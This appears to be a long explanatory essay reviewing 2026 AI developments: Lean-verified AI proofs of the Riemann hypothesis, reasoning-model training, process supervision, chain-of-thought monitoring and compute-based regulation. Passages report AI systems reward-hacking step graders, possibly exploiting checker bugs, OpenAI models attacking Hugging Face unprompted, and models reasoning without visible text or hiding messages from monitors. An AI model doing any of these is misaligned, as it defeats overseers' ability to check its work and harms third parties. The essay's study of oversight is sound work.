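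OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. None of the three had Lean code, but this is only weak evidence that Lean code made a paper less likely to be withdrawn. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so even if Lean made no difference, three unrelated failures would all be in that group 17% of the time, and more often if the papers shared one mistake.

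### The search for the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some well-understood zeros are at the negative even numbers. All the others lie in a strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that they are all on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

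If no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above θ, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^θ. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, the first result of its kind. The Riemann hypothesis would lower θ to 1/2. For x = 10^16, that would reduce the possible error from about 10^14 to about 10^8, ignoring smaller factors.

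In August an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a related question, raising the proven share of zeros on the centre line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said that an employee who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. About 60 agents then spent a day and a half writing Python scripts, testing guesses against known zeros and reviewing one another's arguments. Claude and another employee produced a Lean proof while two mathematicians were studying the paper. Anthropic's annotated transcript shows one agent working through the problem in files of notes and draft proofs, but omits the model's private reasoning.

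Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalization of it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean without a paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which is the best evidence of how the search went.

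Alpöge traces the argument to the mathematician Stepanov, who had proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. If a polynomial of degree 100 vanishes five times at each of N points, then 5N can't exceed 100, so N is at most 20. Higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound, but it is hard to find anything like multiplicity among the whole numbers.

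Alpöge was combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified "toy setting", and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. A chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, replaced multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X, or a thousand lifts for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

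The analogy, the simplified case and the guess about a length are all steps in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge mentions Lean only when he describes the finished argument. The creative part of the search therefore seems to have happened mostly in ordinary language, with an expert guiding it over months. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

The announcement does not say how often Claude tested steps in Lean along the way, though. In September Anthropic had reported that Claude often writes Lean alongside its new proofs, and appears to use the partial formal proofs to test hypotheses, much as it uses numerical checks. The dates are consistent with Claude using Lean throughout or only at the end. Alpöge's timeline ends with the generalized hypothesis on November 16, four days before the release, and by then Claude needed only 30 hours to formalize Fermat's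 Last Theorem. Lean was the last step because it settled whether the proof was right, but Claude may have used it earlier too.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
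4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because Lean only checks that it is well formed.

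People notice an error like this when nobody can prove the statement. An error that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone required both n < 3 and n ≥ 3, for example, the result would be true only because no number meets both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Long definitions make such errors hard to spot. To read Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a person has to understand about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since a wrong entry in the list of groups would probably make the theorem false. The Riemann hypothesis is a much easier case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted.

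Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On the day of Alpöge's release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors. Dozens of other people soon got the same result.

Code can compile and still prove something other than the advertised theorem. For example, it might redefine a key term or add the hard part as an axiom. A tool called comparator guards against this. People write a separate file that contains only the intended statement and relies only on Mathlib, and the tool checks that the theorem in the AI's code is the same one. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

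### Bugs in the kernel

Buzzard's fourth question is about soundness bugs, faults that let a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make every proof suspect. If a kernel accepted 0 = 1, someone could multiply both sides by any number x to get 0 = x. They could then prove that all numbers are equal, and therefore that the real part of every zero of the zeta function is 1/2.

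In August 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, published a postmortem on a soundness bug discovered in Lean's kernel that year. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries, in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after many years with very few. AI models had become very good at finding bugs. People also worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI try this unless someone explicitly told it to.

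The usual protection is to export a proof and run it through several checkers by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and a public collection now has 36. But these checkers all follow Lean's logic, so a flaw in that logic could make them all fail. A verified checker gives stronger protection because it comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement.

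Breitner's first attempt, which he began with Claude on July 30, was a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory. Whenever it simplified one expression to another, it also proved that both stood for the same set. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He later created con-leche, which has a general proof of its own soundness, so it doesn't need to justify each step separately.

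On November 21 the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answers Buzzard's questions one by one. Lean's own kernel had accepted the proof, and so had two verified checkers, con-leche (which was ready just in time) and con-ron, along with several others. The checkers read an exported copy that could not run any code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

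The guarantee still assumes that set theory is free of contradictions, and somebody has to check the proof about the checker. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who have criticised formal verification since the 1970s, count this kind of regress among the basic faults of automated proof in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They have a point, but most mathematicians already make the remaining assumptions when they read a proof on paper.

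### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Szegedy: machines surpass people in general reasoning by about 2029 | On course in mathematics |
| Szegedy: autoformalization will work | Right |
| Szegedy: autoformalization will be how machines learn to reason | Apparently wrong |
| Kontorovich: natural language alone is not enough for reliable professional reasoning | Not tested as worded, but probably wrong in spirit |
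| Kontorovich: AI will help through an adversarial process, probably with a proof assistant | Mostly right |
| Kontorovich: formal data is the bottleneck | Apparently wrong |
| Kontorovich: an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is distant | Wrong |

Szegedy expected translation to come first and problem solving to follow. But language models working in English won Olympiad gold about a year before translation became reliable, and a general-purpose model then did the translating. A weaker version of his feedback loop may still exist, since Claude uses partial Lean proofs to test its ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published full details of their training, so training with Lean may also have improved their models more than outsiders know.

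Nobody can test Kontorovich's first conjecture on today's leading models, because their training includes computer code and plenty of reinforcement learning. He meant it as a reason to start from formal proof, but more than half of OpenAI's papers came with no Lean code. Four days after the release, 17 of the 722 papers had needed withdrawal or repair. That is a good record for unrefereed papers, though further checking will probably find more mistakes.

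His second conjecture was more accurate. Claude's agents refereed each other's work and looked for counterexamples, and proof assistants became the most trusted way to check the results, though they weren't the main source of discoveries. His third conjecture had the order wrong. When AI reached research level, people had written nothing close to a trillion lines of formal proofs, which would be 400,000 times the size of Mathlib, at roughly 2.5 million lines. Models became capable without that human-written material and then produced enormous formal proofs themselves.

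The Riemann proof also surprised other forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus pointed to the 2040s as recently as July and to around 2035 just before the announcement. Many of those forecasts were probably out of date, because people don't update them continuously. Anthropic's August forecast has held up better, since it was only that Claude's techniques at the time would probably not lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The November argument, which has its roots in Stepanov's work, does not obviously contradict that. The remark was a plausible forecast about method, but anyone who took it to mean that a proof was far away misjudged AI's capability.

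### What a certificate settles

A Lean certificate gives very strong evidence that the stated theorem is true, even when nobody understands the proof. A rival proof written without AI shows how much this matters. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis on the day of Alpöge's announcement. According to Torres, another mathematician had already spent months studying it. Roughly eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil reported that AI models had helped several readers find problems in it. The 17-million-line proof had its certificate the day after the announcement.

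The certificate does not show that an accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and faithfully translating the proof in a paper. An AI that only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts can change the argument as it translates, so the theorem may be true while the written proof has a gap. The researchers found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, and a careful translator can still do well on a particular paper.

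A certificate also doesn't explain anything. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced that day by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable paper on a simpler model of fluid flow, followed by a rougher one on Navier–Stokes and then the Riemann proof. DeMillo and Lipton would say that the Riemann proof is hardly mathematics yet. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" because it uses up the limited attention of the people who could do that work.

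The Riemann proof counts against DeMillo and Lipton on belief, since the Lean community declared "full confidence" in it before anyone had digested the argument. People were still essential, but they worked on the statement, the compilation and the checkers. DeMillo and Lipton have a much better case on understanding. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that only one of the original files contained any comments. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the tools it needed.

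At first this looked very much like Kontorovich's nightmare, but that changed within days. On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000 with documentation. The November 20 proof had been 17 times as long as Kontorovich's million lines, and the compact edition was about one-thirteenth as long. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the compact edition.

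An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. Number theory first gives an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. Analysis then shows that any zero to the right of the centre line would break that bound. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs across the line, so there can be none to the left either.

The first stage is by far the hardest. Rubinstein has used several AI models to write a 265-page guide to the proof, as Kontorovich had predicted in a footnote, but the central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Anyone who wants to use the new ideas on another problem needs that missing part, and the certificate does not help with it.

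Someone who only needs to know whether an AI's theorem is true is in a better position. The kernel could check the proofs even though they came from general-purpose language models, which neither Szegedy nor Kontorovich had expected to get so far without much more formal mathematics. But the hypothesis was a favourable case because it had a short statement that experts had already checked. Such a statement is rarely available for software or the physical world. A laboratory that was counting on Lean in July 2025 would also have had to pay human readers or wait about a year for reliable translation.

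## Reasoning models: tree search and graded steps were expected, reward for final answers worked

The language models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Before then, researchers had two main ideas for getting language models to reason well. One was to search through many possible lines of thought, much as AlphaZero searches through chess moves, and the other was to grade each step of the reasoning. In the simpler method that was publicly shown to work, developers let the model write any chain of thought and rewarded it when the final answer was right.

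### Searching a tree of thoughts

A language model normally writes its answer one token at a time and can't delete what it has written. Yao and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which cites Monte Carlo tree search and Newell and Simon's early work on problem solving. The language model generates several possible next steps, or "thoughts", and rates how promising each one looks. A conventional search program then keeps only the best ones.

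Their best-known test was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search might go like this:

1. The model proposes some first moves, such as 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, and 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. It judges whether each set of numbers can still make 24. The second set can't, so the program drops it.
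3. From 6, 9 and 13 the model proposes 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 6 and 4.
4. It finishes with 6 × 4 = 24.

GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of hard games with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with tree search. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) noted that exploring many thoughts takes a lot of inference compute.

The Game of 24 also suits search unusually well because its possible moves can all be listed, unlike the steps of a mathematical proof or a legal argument. Four numbers make six pairs, and each pair has at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). That allows at most 36 first moves, 18 second moves and 6 third moves, or 3,888 complete games.

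### Grading every step

The other idea was to train a reward model, a network that scores solutions, to judge each step of the reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared this method, called process supervision, with outcome supervision, which uses only final answers.

One of their problems describes a fraction that equals 2/5 and has a denominator 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and asks for the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 2(3x − 7). The table shows grades for three invented ways of finishing the solution from there.

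| Ending | Step grading | Final-answer grading |
|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14 | Both steps right | Right |
| 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7 | First step wrong | Wrong |
| 5x = 6x + 14, so x = 14 | First step wrong | Right |

In the last row, two sign errors cancel out, so final-answer grading gives the solution the same score as a sound one. Step grading detects the errors, and in the middle row it also shows where the mistake is.

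OpenAI had to pay people to grade the steps. They graded about 800,000, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the team favoured for grading the solutions that its current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Smaller experiments suggested that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

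The trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with five steps at 98% each scores 90%. If one of those steps falls to 10%, the solution scores 9%.

To test the reward models, the team had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, the set of competition problems. The step-trained reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On recent American school exams and contests, it chose from 100 attempts per question and was right 72.9% of the time. The outcome-trained model scored 63.8% on the same questions, only slightly better than the 61.3% from taking the most common answer.

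The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human graders, and step grading again did better. In an earlier study of grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues (2022) had found little difference in final performance between the two methods.

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped that step grading would prove "both more performant and more aligned" than outcome supervision if the results held outside mathematics. But the experiment measured only how well a reward model picks from finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, and called training it with reinforcement learning a natural next step. Their result therefore gives little evidence about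 which kind of reward is best for teaching a model to reason.

### Rewarding only the answer

OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought productively. The model improved with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. But OpenAI didn't publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought.

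Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a language model that had only been through pretraining, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. On the fraction problem, the training would go roughly like this:

1. An instruction tells the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer.
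2. The model writes a group of attempts, say 16. They differ because it chooses tokens partly at random.
3. A program compares each final answer with 14 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It also rewards correct use of the markers. No person or model grades the reasoning.
4. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58 (leaving out the reward for the markers).
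5. Training makes every token in the right attempts slightly more likely and every token in the wrong ones slightly less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move at once.

The loop then continues with other problems. For programming tasks, the program can check the code by running it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, stresses that all of R1-Zero's rewards came from simple rules like these. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard, as they did for OpenAI's Lean prover in 2022.

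Reward for the final answer is a very crude signal. In a right answer of 5,000 tokens, each token gets the same credit, even if it belongs to a wrong turn or to a pair of errors that cancelled out. But over many attempts, useful habits such as checking a result appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so training strengthens them. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from about 16% to over 70%, and its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though nobody had rewarded length.

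R1-Zero also learned to abandon a failing approach and start again. This is a kind of search, but it happens within a single piece of text, without a separate program managing a tree. The people who expected AlphaZero's methods to carry over to language were therefore partly right. Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learned from its own attempts and was rewarded only for the final result.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek made the finished model, R1, in four stages:

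- It trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
- It repeated the reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
- It collected the best answers from that model, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those.
- It finished with reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, using preference models to reward helpful and harmless answers.

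The reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

### Why trees and graded steps failed for DeepSeek

DeepSeek had tried both expected methods. For tree search, it divided answers into parts and trained a second network, called a value model, to estimate which partial answers were promising. But a language model chooses each token from around 100,000 options, far more than a chess program has for each move, so there are around 10^50 ways to continue an answer by ten tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to search. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search tended to settle on mediocre answers.

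The search also depended heavily on the value model, which was hard to train. AlphaZero's search produces better games to learn from, and training on them improves the network, which makes the next search better. DeepSeek found that a value model could help when answering questions, but DeepSeek couldn't reproduce this cycle of improvement.

Step grading had other problems. In general reasoning, it is hard to separate one step from the next or to tell whether a step is right. Automatic graders weren't reliable enough, and grading by hand would have taken too many people. A learned grader also led to reward hacking, in which the model finds text that scores well without being good, so DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek agreed that step-trained reward models are good at picking the best of several answers, which Lightman and colleagues had measured, but it didn't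 think their benefit in training justified the extra computation.

Long chains of thought probably made step grading harder still. Lightman and colleagues graded each solution only as far as its first mistake, which is sensible for a short solution. But a reasoning model often makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, and a grader that stops at the first mistake would mark down the whole solution. Multiplying together the probabilities that each step is correct also penalises length. A chain of 500 steps, each with a 98% probability of being correct, would score about 0.004%.

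These were one company's attempts, and DeepSeek itself said they didn't show that either method was incapable of working.

### What has come back since

Outsiders don't know how closely OpenAI, Google and Anthropic follow DeepSeek's training method. Some leading systems, however, have combined long chains of thought with a simple kind of search. OpenAI's o1 got its best AIME score, 93%, by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and using a learned scoring function to choose among them. Google's Deep Think explored several lines of thought in parallel at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither company has said whether it also graded individual steps in training.

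Tree search has done best where a program can check each move, as in Harmonic's search for Lean proofs. For reasoning in ordinary language, step grading has returned more than tree search has, mostly as an addition to checked answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, says much as DeepSeek does that rewards for final answers are easier to collect and harder to exploit than rewards for steps, but don't show which step helped. *VeriGate* (2026) tries to add step rewards to DeepSeek's algorithm without losing the reliability of a checked answer.

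Other researchers are trying to avoid human step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check each step against a declared rule for that kind of step's inputs and outputs, and it cites separate work that trains step graders with formal verification tools. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, reasons about it and predicts whether the answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction, but the model gets better at checking the steps because doing so helps it predict. The same paper calls step-level reward models a central component of current methods for using extra computation at answer time. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that graded steps would matter was therefore partly right, but rewards for final answers came first, and the newer methods mostly build on them.

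### The plan to supervise process

Some safety researchers wanted graded steps for a different reason. Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued in 2022 that developers should "supervise process, not outcomes". Builders can trust a process-based system because it consists of small steps that people understand, whereas an outcome-based system learns whatever produces good results. Engineers couldn't rehearse the James Webb Space Telescope's unfolding in space, so they too based their trust on understanding the steps.

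Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of finding out whether iron supplements would help someone. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for relevance and bias, discard the poor ones and summarise the rest. People could show a model how to do each task and correct its work, without waiting years to see whether the advice was good or training the whole system to get good ratings.

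Ought thought this would let AI help with work whose results are slow or impossible to measure, such as policy and long-range forecasting. It also thought the AI would be safe "by construction", because a system that isn't trained on outcomes has no incentive to game them. For a powerful outcome-based system, the easiest way to a high score might be to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that measure the outcomes.

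Ought hoped that most systems would be largely process-based by the time AI became transformative, but it did not predict this and thought either approach could still win. It called outcome-based optimisation an attractor because developers can nearly always improve a system on a given measure by training all of it on that measure, after which the parts lose their separate meanings. It noted that vision and language research had already moved in this direction, and that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process.

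The success of o1 and R1 removed the main safeguard in this plan. DeepSeek gives one reward for the whole attempt, so training strengthens any reasoning that leads to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it. The method also doesn't directly help with Ought's long-range tasks, because they have no answer key.

Experience with gaming is mixed so far. Ought worried about systems that game their outcome measures, but in mathematics DeepSeek's model could exploit the step grader, while a program that compares a final answer with the correct one is very hard to fool. Ought's argument is stronger for agents that do open-ended work, because success there is usually measured by a rough substitute for what people want. A learned step grader also differs somewhat from what Ought had in mind, since a model trained with one is still optimising a score.

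Versions of the plan still exist. *thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea through Ought to Paul Christiano and says it is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under MONA, an overseer who thinks about long-term effects approves or rejects each action, and the AI gets no reward for what happens later.

### Reasoning that people can read

Ought had wanted steps that people could understand, and training on final answers produced something similar without anyone planning it. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each token, so to solve a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Because it learned to write from human text, these notes are mostly in ordinary language, and people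 or other models can check them for signs of misbehaviour.

Rewarding only the final answer puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought to look good. Grading the steps, as safety researchers preferred, could have taught models to write reasoning that pleased the grader but didn't reflect how they reached their answers, which might have made the text less informative. But rewarding only the answer doesn't keep the reasoning readable either, as R1-Zero's mixing of languages showed.

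In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere called readable reasoning a unique opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. They warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and that the opportunity might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

Reading chains of thought has already proved useful. Hashim reports that it helped OpenAI catch misaligned behaviour in 2025 while the company was training a new model. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026) that the models' chains of thought were one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

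The evidence that models' chains of thought will remain monitorable weakened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought, and presented this as reassuring. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better text prediction and some design changes improve models' ability to reason without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI considers its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

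The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI had predicted the general direction in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.), which drew on interviews with 25 experts.

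According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

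### The "AI 2027" forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, had predicted a more complete loss of readable reasoning. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain gives its AI "neuralese", a way of thinking that does not pass through text.

The argument for neuralese is that a model could carry more information from one step to the next by feeding lists of numbers back into itself in place of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. Each step of the calculation inside the network produces a list of several thousand numbers. A list of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. People would probably find such lists very hard to interpret.

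The forecasters said leading companies had apparently not adopted neuralese yet because it makes training much slower. When a model learns from existing text, it can predict all the words of a sentence at once, because the earlier words are already known. With neuralese, it would have to finish each step before starting the next. They forecast that by April 2027 the tradeoff would look much better, because techniques would improve and companies would devote a larger share of training to the stages after pretraining. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes another version of the passage, which says only that research would have reduced the loss of efficiency and increased the gain in performance.

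In September 2026 the forecast looked close to coming true. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in Astra. A model with this design runs some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation without writing out its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if true this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report but replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 warning.

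By Pachocki's figure, Astra is not a neuralese model. It still has to write down much of its reasoning, and GPT-4 could do little without writing its reasoning down. Kahn found that several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder even without such design changes. OpenAI's November study partly supports both sides. It found that some designs improve unwritten reasoning, but so does better text prediction, which developers can get from scaling alone.

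The forecast date, April 2027, is still four months away. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. If the same delay applied to neuralese, which is a big assumption, the forecast date would move to between December 2027 and May 2028.

This was unusually careful for a forecast about method. It gave a mechanism, a date and reasons for the delay, and it listed alternatives. Models might learn to think in an efficient artificial language, or developers might train English reasoning to look nice until models could hide messages in it. The forecasters also said that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make their story considerably more optimistic.

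The change that AISI and OpenAI measured in late 2026 doesn't quite match any of these. The models still write English, but they can now solve harder problems without it, so a monitor may read every word and still miss part of the reasoning.

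## Rules based on training compute: larger training runs were expected to drive progress

Reasoning models also caused trouble for lawmakers. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have decided which AI models need extra oversight by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. These rules are based on the assumption that the most capable models will have the largest training runs.

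### Where the assumption came from

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. They found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, which is the basis of the case for scaling. With their exponent of about 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described such returns as "extremely poor" in an essay listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, though he also called scaling a huge success. A model with slightly lower loss can often do things that the previous one couldn't do at all.

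Researchers at DeepMind refined the formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants that the team fitted to its experiments. For a fixed amount of compute, a model did best with about 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting the same compute badly between parameters and tokens produced a worse model, so compute was an imperfect guide to capability even then.

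Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the same idea in a 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

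Nobody knew how much computation training would require, so Cotra drew several estimates from biology. The lowest, about 10^24 operations, is based on the computation a brain does while a person grows up, assuming about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). The highest, about 10^41, covers all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these, which assume a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain and use scaling results to calculate how much training it would need. She then projected cheaper chips, more spending and better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

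Cotra's forecast included better algorithms as well as more compute. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed every two to three years, a fourfold to eightfold reduction over six years that a fixed legal threshold does not account for.

But training compute has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer can calculate it before training starts, while a capability test needs a finished model. Very large training runs also cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so a high threshold exempts most companies.

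### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 | What developers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties have applied since August 2025 | Training before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Training, with no mention of later fine-tuning |
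| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California, after amendments |

In Europe, a model above the training-compute threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature originally also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on a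 stronger model's outputs.

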